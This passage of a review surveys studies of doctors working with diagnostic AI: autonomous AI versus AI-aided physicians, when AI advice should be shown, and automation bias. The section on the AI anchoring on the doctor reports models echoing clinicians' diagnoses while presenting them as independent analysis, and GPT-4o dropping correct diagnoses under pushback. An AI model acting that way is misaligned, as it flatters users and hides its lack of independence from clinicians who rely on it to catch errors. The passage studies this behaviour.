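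Pooled evidence on LLMs in medicine is more limited. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with an LLM didn't consistently outperform the LLM alone in studies that compared clinicians alone, the LLM alone, and the two together. They also found no overall time saving, but that estimate came from only three studies and could be off by more than four minutes in either direction. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

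*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies published from 2015 to October 2025, found that most reported benefits. The evidence came mainly from diagnostic interpretation. Most studies measured task performance rather than patient outcomes, so the reported benefits don't establish that patients fared better.

### What models can do alone

*Evaluating generative AI in medical diagnosis* analyzes 83 studies from 2018 to 2024. Some models matched non-expert doctors, but overall the models performed worse than experts. Models have done much better in newer studies.

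Brodeur and colleagues, in *Science*, tested an OpenAI reasoning model, a type of LLM that works through a problem before it answers. Part of their study used records of 76 real patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel in Boston. The model and two experienced doctors gave diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, using only the text available at each point, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). The model did better overall. At triage, when the least information was available, it was exactly right or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the better of the two doctors.

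One of the patients had a pulmonary embolism, improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model correctly attributed the decline to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart. A suggestion like that could help a team that had anchored on the wrong explanation, if the team saw it and took it seriously. But the model was run on past records, so we don't know whether this team would have changed its mind.

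The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a system from TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions that takes a history, orders tests and interprets the results itself inside a simulated hospital record. On 311 emergency cases it reached the correct diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four experienced specialists working under the same conditions reached 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists 71.1%. MIRA's accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. All the cases belonged to eight disease categories, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis in the hospital's records, which could itself be wrong.

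*Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported a similar result for MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that chooses tests step by step. It was more accurate than generalist doctors in a simulation, and its tests had a lower estimated cost.

In most of these studies, the AI tested "alone" still relied on information that clinicians had recorded. Clinicians wrote the summaries in the 2024 vignettes. Doctors and nurses had examined the emergency patients and decided what to record before the OpenAI model read the records. MIRA asked its own questions, but a second AI played the patient and answered from the existing medical record. A breathless woman in an emergency department may forget to mention her hospital stay, and somebody has to notice that her leg is swollen. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers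 on the *Science* study, told KIOS that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

### Would patients be better off without the doctor in the loop?

In an August 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) extended these results, arguing that AI alone is likely to provide better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors, whether or not they use AI. They were responding to *A Giant Leap*, a book in which the physician Robert Wachter predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

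They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing tests. For example, epocrates reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. They also argue that adding a person to a consistently better AI makes the result worse, citing the 106 experiments and GPT-4's 92% against 76% for doctors who used it. They say clinicians are unreliable judges of when to trust a model, and experts are especially inclined to reject its advice. They expect the gap to widen, writing in a passage quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* that AI is improving quickly while relying on it threatens doctors' own skills.

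They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some, perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and doctors work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors. The CheXpert chest X-ray experiment doesn't fit that exception well, because the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists and showing them its output didn't help on average.

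The argument depends most on its second step, which holds only if the AI is consistently better than the people using it. Prof. Valmed alone did no better than the doctors who used it, and the students in Roemer and colleagues' trial beat their LLM. None of the trials above found that doctors diagnosed less accurately on average with AI than without it. The argument says that doctors using AI do worse than AI working alone, which is no reason to take AI away from a doctor who is going to see the patient anyway.

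The choice of evidence is also open to criticism. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues dismissed the 83-study analysis because 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet the 92% they rely on comes from GPT-4. Newer models would probably strengthen their case about how well AI diagnoses alone. That wouldn't show how doctors perform with those models, since clearer explanations or better-timed objections could also improve doctors' diagnoses. Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

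The American Medical Association, which has a stake because it represents doctors, rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show which arrangement makes fewer errors. Whyte also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

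Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his complaint that many of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments and that not all of them support the thesis. He also cited a February 2026 study in which most patients couldn't communicate effectively with LLMs and so didn't benefit from the information the models could provide. This is a direct problem for autonomous diagnosis, where patients have to give their history without a clinician's help. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction concerned the next four years.

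*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) takes a position between the two. Wachter agrees that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, a skill many doctors had thought would remain human. TecnoAndroid reports that he also accepts that the human sometimes makes the result worse. But he thinks the *JAMA* commentary undervalues the work doctors do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, such as breaking bad news, and that patients will still want doctors to do it. The association has also made a partial concession. The framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society that same week says that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

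Neither side can cite a trial that compares a doctor, a current AI and the two together on the same live patients, with the AI gathering its own information. The *JAMA* article extrapolates from cases where someone else had already gathered most of the facts. The association assumes that a doctor supervising a strong model will catch more errors than they introduce, and the pooled results give some reason to doubt that.

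## Does it matter whether the AI or the clinician goes first?

Whoever sets up an AI tool can decide when the clinician sees its answer. In a first-opinion workflow, the clinician sees it before committing to a diagnosis, and in a second-opinion workflow, only afterwards. There is a reasonable argument for each order, and both concern anchoring.

The argument for showing the AI's suggestions early is that a doctor's first hypotheses steer the rest of the investigation, so late suggestions come when the doctor's opinion is harder to change. Late suggestions may also be worse, because the software has only the information the doctor thought worth collecting.

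The argument for showing the AI's answer late is that doctors who see it first may anchor on it and have no independent view to check it against. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), a simulator trial that didn't involve AI, gives some idea of the risk. Of the 21 doctors who started without a suggested diagnosis, 20 got the right answer, compared with 15 of the 23 who started with a wrong one. Six of those 23 gave the wrong suggestion as their final diagnosis. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference had already crossed their threshold, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overstate effects.

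### Early lists for general practitioners

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested early and late suggestions on 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, much like the woman in the emergency department, had a pulmonary embolism that looked like a chest infection.

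The GPs read a short description and then asked for any further information they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. The list had 17 entries on average and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A second group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the conditions that their questions hadn't ruled out. A third group saw no list.

The GPs were right in 69% of cases with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list. Only the early list was significantly better than no list. Kostopoulou and colleagues report no direct test between the early and late lists, and the confidence intervals for the two overlap, so these results don't show that the early list is better than the late one.

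In a more realistic follow-up, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs saw actors playing patients in a mock surgery. The list was built into the GPs' usual record software and appeared as soon as they entered the main complaint. Accuracy was 58.3% with the list and 49.5% without it. Consultations lasted about 40 seconds longer with the list, though this difference could be due to chance. The GPs always used the list in their second session, so practice might explain some of the gain in accuracy, although accuracy didn't clearly improve during either session. The study didn't test showing the list later in the consultation.

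The lists in these studies were quite unlike a typical LLM answer. In the 2014 trial, the correct diagnosis was always on the list, and the entries were in random order, so no entry stood out as the answer. An LLM that opens with "most likely pneumonia" gives the doctor a much stronger anchor. The two studies are good evidence for reminding doctors of the possibilities early, but they provide little evidence on whether to tell them early which diagnosis is most likely.

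It also isn't clear why the lists helped. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) expected the lists to make doctors less sure of their first idea, but they found no consistent effect in three online experiments. Doctors who saw their own diagnosis on the list later changed it 9% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers had removed it and 18% when there was no list. Seeing it there may have reassured them. Unlike the GPs in the earlier studies, these doctors had to name a diagnosis before the list appeared, and even that small commitment may have made the list less useful.

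### Radiologists who answered first

The best-known evidence for the other side comes from a study of dog X-rays. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 images for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's readings together with the image. The other eight recorded their own readings first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

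The AI gave each finding a confidence score and showed a red flag if the score was 60% or more. Findings that score 59% and 61% are nearly the same, so if radiologists report the second far more often, the flag is probably the reason. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the 60% threshold and 48% of those just above it, a difference of 28 percentage points. Among those who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%, a difference of 15 points, so the flag had about half as much influence.

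On findings that radiologists usually agree about, that influence made those who saw the AI first more accurate when it was correct (96%, compared with 94% for the others) and less accurate when it was incorrect (62% compared with 66%). Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI first, 90% for the others, and 94% for the AI alone.

The radiologists who answered first barely used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 readings, and only about 5% even when the AI disagreed with them. Answering first protected their independence, but mainly because they ignored the second opinion. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that they rarely changed their readings because reopening a finished task takes effort. *The Devil's Advocate*, a seminar abstract about an experiment with 30 rehabilitation doctors, proposes that senior doctors may feel threatened because late advice openly contradicts a judgment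 they have already made.

Doctors don't always ignore late advice, though. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, an LLM system, on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. Five junior specialists first diagnosed the cases alone. Seeing PULSE's answers then led each of them to correct between 35% and 47% of their mistakes. Their final diagnoses followed PULSE more closely than those of six other doctors who had it from the start, the opposite of what happened with the radiologists. Accuracy was similar in both groups.

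The groups were small and not randomized, so the reversal may not mean much, but it has a plausible explanation. Junior specialists working alone were right in only about a third of these cases and probably knew they were struggling. The radiologists were right about 90% of the time and had less reason to reconsider.

### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) directly compared AI-first and clinician-first workflows. They reused the six vignettes and the 19-point scale from the 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a collaborator. The 70 doctors were 39 residents and 31 fully trained physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to complete as many cases as they could.

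| Step | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The doctor pastes the case into the AI | The doctor answers the case using ordinary, non-AI resources |
| 2 | The AI lists five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps | The doctor pastes the case and their own answers into the AI |
| 3 | The doctor can question the AI and ask it to compare its views with theirs | The AI gives its own analysis, then a table that compares the two and critiques each diagnosis |
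| 4 | The doctor submits their answers | The doctor can question the AI, then keeps or revises the original answers |

Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with ordinary resources only. Both AI workflows were significantly better than ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between them was not significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favor of AI second to 8 points in favor of AI first. Published figures for GPT-4 alone range from 87% to 90%.

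The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these parts, which are worth only 4 of the 19 points, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. This was also a secondary outcome, and the statistical test seems to have treated each case as independent, although each doctor contributed about four, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

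Unlike the radiologists, these doctors made real use of a second opinion. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and otherwise stayed the same. In eight of the 52, the score rose from 0 to 4, the maximum. Only one of the 12 drops was more than one point.

No group in the trial worked without AI throughout. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors in the second-opinion group, so their 7-point gain includes anything they would have gained just by looking at the case again. They also knew that help was coming and may have tried less hard at first. But 75% is probably a fair baseline, because doctors with only ordinary resources had a median score of 74% in the 2024 trial.

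Everett and colleagues also randomized sessions rather than individual doctors. Up to five doctors joined each online session, and all of them got the same workflow. As a result, one group had 27 doctors and the other had 43, and more than half of the AI-first doctors came from Beth Israel in Boston, compared with about a third of the others. The main analysis accounted for differences between doctors but not between sessions, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

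Finally, the trial was large enough to detect a 10-point difference between the workflows, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. GPT-4 also did very well on these six cases, so seeing its answer first carried little risk. The result could differ with a less accurate AI.

### When the AI anchors on the doctor

While running the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the doctor had just typed. GPT-4 had instructions to analyze the case before considering the doctor's answers. But an LLM generates its output from all the text it has received, and telling it to disregard part of that text doesn't remove that part's influence.

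Everett and colleagues then checked 29 cases from each workflow. When the doctor had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI had gone first, its list included all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. This analysis was unplanned and covered only two vignettes, but the difference for diagnoses was 14 cases to one. The AI listed five diagnoses, so in those 14 cases at most two could be ones the doctor hadn't considered.

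This makes the AI's agreement much less informative. Suppose an AI that hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis agrees with it 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 40% of the time when the doctor is wrong. If the doctor starts out 50% sure, agreement should raise that to 69%. Now suppose showing the AI the doctor's diagnosis turns three quarters of its disagreements into agreements. It then agrees 97.5% of the time when the doctor is right and 85% of the time when the doctor is wrong, so its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only to 53%.

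When the AI disagrees, that should still lower the doctor's confidence to 14%, but it now disagrees with only 15% of the doctor's wrong diagnoses, down from 60%. A doctor who wants a second opinion to catch mistakes therefore loses most of the benefit, and can't tell from the output, because the AI presents its list as its own analysis. The 52 improved cases show that a second opinion can still be useful despite this drift toward the doctor's diagnosis, but not how many more cases an independent one would have improved.

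A larger follow-up found that the problem varies a lot between models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 published cases through 21 versions of eight models, with different settings. Each version saw the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or with a flawed set that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's input made the models include the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it. The flawed input made them include it 5 points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10 points without reasoning and 2 to 4 points at higher reasoning settings.

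Models that resist a doctor's mistakes can also resist corrections. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, and it switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one every time. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis about 6% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before telling it what the doctor thinks.

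The doctor can still go first if a program sends the AI only the case, hides the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis, and then shows both. The X-ray AI in the dog study worked this way, and PULSE also diagnosed from the case alone. With real patients the separation would be less complete, because the doctor writes the notes the AI reads. If the woman's record says "day 2 of antibiotics for pneumonia", the AI has already seen the doctor's diagnosis.

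## What do clinicians do when the suggestion is wrong?

In the trial that tested both orders, GPT-4 did so well on the six vignettes that it gave the doctors little bad advice. To study how clinicians handle bad advice, researchers usually have to insert errors into an AI's output or choose cases the AI gets wrong.

### Doctors trained to question ChatGPT

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately put errors into some of the ChatGPT recommendations they offered doctors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), ordinary resources, or both. Half the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the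 other half got recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the same scoring scheme as the 2024 GPT-4 trial. Doctors given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

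Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points.

That gap combines the harm from flawed advice with the loss of the good advice that the other doctors had. Suppose doctors scored 85% on the three cases with good advice and 62% with flawed advice. If they would have scored 75% on their own, the good advice added 10 points and the flawed advice took away 13. If they would have scored only 65%, the flawed advice took away just 3 points, and the other 20 points of the gap are help they never got. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no group working without AI.

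It also included no untrained doctors, as Sánchez points out. Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from bad advice, but it may still have reduced the harm. The same team has since tested a way to get doctors to scrutinize AI advice more closely, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than an AI's own. In the lung pathology trial, PulmoFoundation tended to make mistakes on slides that the pathologists also found hard. An error inserted into an otherwise sound answer can fall on an easy case, where the doctor is more likely to notice it.

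There is some evidence that doctors would make similar mistakes with a human adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. However, the sample of readers was small, and the researchers deliberately chose examinations with many AI errors.

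### Pathologists and the 25% threshold

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen.

Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumor DNA for a genetic test. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that falls below that level, the test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the reference answer. They used a working AI system, so its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

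In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the participant crossed the threshold to the AI's side. In 29 of these, the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assisted estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. The comparable rate in the lung pathology trial is 0.2%, presumably in large part because that AI was wrong much less often.

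By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both results can be true because an improvement from 80% to 70% doesn't cross the threshold, while a slip from 23% to 27% does. Since such small changes count, some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 23% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later without any help, and no group repeated the task unaided, so we don't know how often that happens.

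Moving partway toward the AI's figure was usually enough to put participants on the wrong side. Their final estimates behaved like a weighted average, with 0.55 on their own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Someone who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would finish at roughly 29%.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this shift toward the AI's advice as anchoring. But averaging is also a sensible way to use a second opinion that is about as good as your own, so the weight participants gave the AI's advice doesn't by itself show a bias. More worryingly, participants still moved toward the advice when it was poor, though not as far.

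### What time pressure changed

For half the images in each round, participants worked against a ten-second countdown. The AI led them to abandon a correct assessment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 cases in each condition, they didn't test the difference in severity statistically.

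There is better evidence that participants relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly.

Pathologists can be right to rely more on the AI when they are rushed, because their own estimates become less reliable. When participants worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so the AI may have reduced the effect of hurrying. The danger is that rushed pathologists rely more on the AI whether or not it is right about the image. The countdown also only roughly imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

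### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician who follows bad advice may notice the error later, because the patients' outcomes won't match what the AI predicted. In two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*) tested whether doctors learn from such outcomes. The experiments concern treatment, so they are evidence on whether doctors discover that an AI is unreliable, but not on how they revise a diagnosis.

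Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

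| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug, either label | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug, either label | 20% | 70% |
| Got the drug: "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Got the drug: "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
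| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients whom the AI had labeled high-sensitivity, of whom 19 recovered, and about 17 with the other label, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rate was 70% in both groups, so the physicians could have seen that the label didn't matter. They still rated the drug as much more effective for the patients labeled high-sensitivity.

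In the second experiment, the physicians' own choices made it harder to see that the drug was useless. A physician who gives it to 23 of the 30 "sensitive" patients sees about 16 of them recover. About five of the seven untreated patients recover too, but that is easy to overlook. By treating the patients the AI recommended treating, the physicians collected evidence that seemed to support the AI. The more often a physician gave the drug, the more effective they tended to think it was.

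Something similar could happen in diagnosis, although these experiments don't test it. If an AI doesn't flag the woman's clot and nobody orders a CT scan, her doctor may never learn that the AI missed it.

It was reasonable for the physicians to defer to the AI at first. Vinas and colleagues told them almost nothing about it, and a doctor with no knowledge of a disease might reasonably assume that someone had validated the software. The physicians also had none of the history or test results that would normally help them question a label. But these reasons don't explain why they still rated the drug differently for the two groups after 60 results. The experiments also don't show that an AI's labels are more persuasive than anyone else's, because every label came from the AI. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that weren't described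 as coming from an AI.

### Does experience protect?

The best-known evidence that wrong suggestions sway clinicians, at least partly, is a mammography experiment that predates the current generation of AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

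| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

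As in the ChatGPT trial, nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drops combine the effect of bad advice with the loss of good advice. An inexperienced radiologist working alone might have been right about only half of them. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but the percentages don't apply to a real screening programme.

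Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested real AI software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans, both with and without the software. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the sites of these false alarms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

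Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks first. That order may have made the false alarms more persuasive, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to an LLM when they saw its answer before forming their own. Seeing the marks first evidently didn't sway the three experts, but three people are too few to show that experts in general would resist.

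### Why experience may not predict who benefits

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion with a much larger group in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analyzed data on 140 radiologists from the CheXpert chest X-ray experiment to find out who became more accurate with AI. The effect varied a good deal between radiologists, from a 1.4-point decrease in average error to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point probability scale.

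Yu and colleagues found that three factors did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI: having more than six years of experience, specializing in chest imaging and having used AI tools before. Radiologists predicted to gain more, based on all three factors together, improved by an average of 0.07 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. The AI's accuracy mattered more, and radiologists did worse when its predictions were further from the truth.

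Radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict how much they benefited from it either, which contradicts the common belief that AI helps weaker readers most. Yu and colleagues show how a study can mistakenly support that belief. A radiologist who misjudges several X-rays by bad luck when working alone will probably do better on a second look at the same X-rays with AI, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. The radiologist then appears to be both a weak reader and someone whom AI helps a lot. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between skill and benefit when they measured both on the same X-rays, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate X-rays for each.

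This accounts for some reports that weaker readers gain more, but not those that group readers by training or years in practice, because luck on a particular set of cases doesn't affect which group a reader is in. In the lung pathology trial, junior pathologists gained almost three times as much as senior ones. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, concludes that less experienced readers generally gain most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports the same tendency in several studies, but notes that many of them had only one reader at a given level of experience. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference in errors by experience with mammograms or with AI.

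Some of these results can be reconciled, because a clinician who is better at resisting bad advice doesn't necessarily benefit more from AI overall. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. It corrects a novice's mistakes 12 times and misleads the novice 8 times, for a net gain of 4. It corrects an expert's mistakes 6 times and misleads the expert twice, also for a net gain of 4. The expert is misled far less often when the AI is wrong, yet a study of overall benefit would find that experience makes no difference.

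The two studies also compared different groups. Kim and colleagues' novices were residents with 6 to 12 months in brain imaging, whereas Yu and colleagues divided practising radiologists at six years of experience. Experience could matter a lot in the first year or two and much less after that.

### Confidence

Inexperienced doctors may follow bad advice partly because they doubt themselves. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Given those beliefs, it made sense for them to defer. Their mistake was overrating the AI, which ten correct suggestions in a row had encouraged them to do.

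Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the tumor-cell AI on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and found an average of about 0.5. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, such as from under 5 years to 5–10 years. It was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though that result was only borderline significant.

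Confidence in the final, AI-assisted estimate showed the opposite pattern: each extra point of confidence was associated with 0.08 more reliance. People may have followed the AI more because they were confident, but it's at least as likely that they became more confident because their answer now agreed with the AI's. If agreement did raise their confidence, a doctor's confidence after seeing a suggestion is a poor guide to whether the doctor has checked it.

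General opinions about AI also seem to be a poor guide to how physicians use it. In Vinas and colleagues' first drug experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they had found this one predicted how often they gave the drug. On average, they rated the AI's labels 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, even though the labels were meaningless.

### Rejecting correct advice

The pathologists in the lung trial left 41% of their mistakes uncorrected when the AI had the right answer. Studies of wrong suggestions don't measure this kind of error, so they can give the impression that clinicians trust AI too much.

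Emergency doctors in Turkey ignored correct alerts at about the same rate. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 doctors 20 chest X-rays. Half showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall and can quickly become fatal. The doctors first said whether they saw one, then looked at the same X-ray with the AI's output and said whether they would order a CT scan.

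On the five X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, doctors answered "no" 339 times. The AI then drew a box around the pneumothorax and labelled it. The doctor decided to order a CT scan in 211 of those cases, but not in the other 128 (38%).

Some of those 128 may not be rejections. A doctor convinced by the alert might have felt that the X-ray was clear enough without a CT scan, and the survey didn't collect revised diagnoses. Nearly a third of all responses were also inconsistent, such as reporting a pneumothorax and then saying that the AI had made a scan unnecessary. Cırıl and colleagues also included only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so a doctor who accepted every suggestion without checking it would have appeared to perform ideally.

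Experience seems to protect less against rejecting a correct suggestion than against accepting a wrong one. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists misrated 18% of mammograms when the suggested category was correct, and inexperienced radiologists misrated 20%. The pathologists who estimated tumor cells also seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own estimates, whether or not the AI was right.

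### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A clinician who disagrees with an AI doesn't know which of them is right, so they have to decide how convincing a suggestion must be before they accept it. Suppose 80% of the AI's correct suggestions look plausible to the clinician and 50% look compelling, while 50% of its wrong suggestions look plausible and 20% look compelling. The table shows what happens in 100 disagreements in which either the clinician or the AI is right.

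| | Doctor accepts any plausible suggestion | Doctor accepts only compelling suggestions |
|---|---|---|
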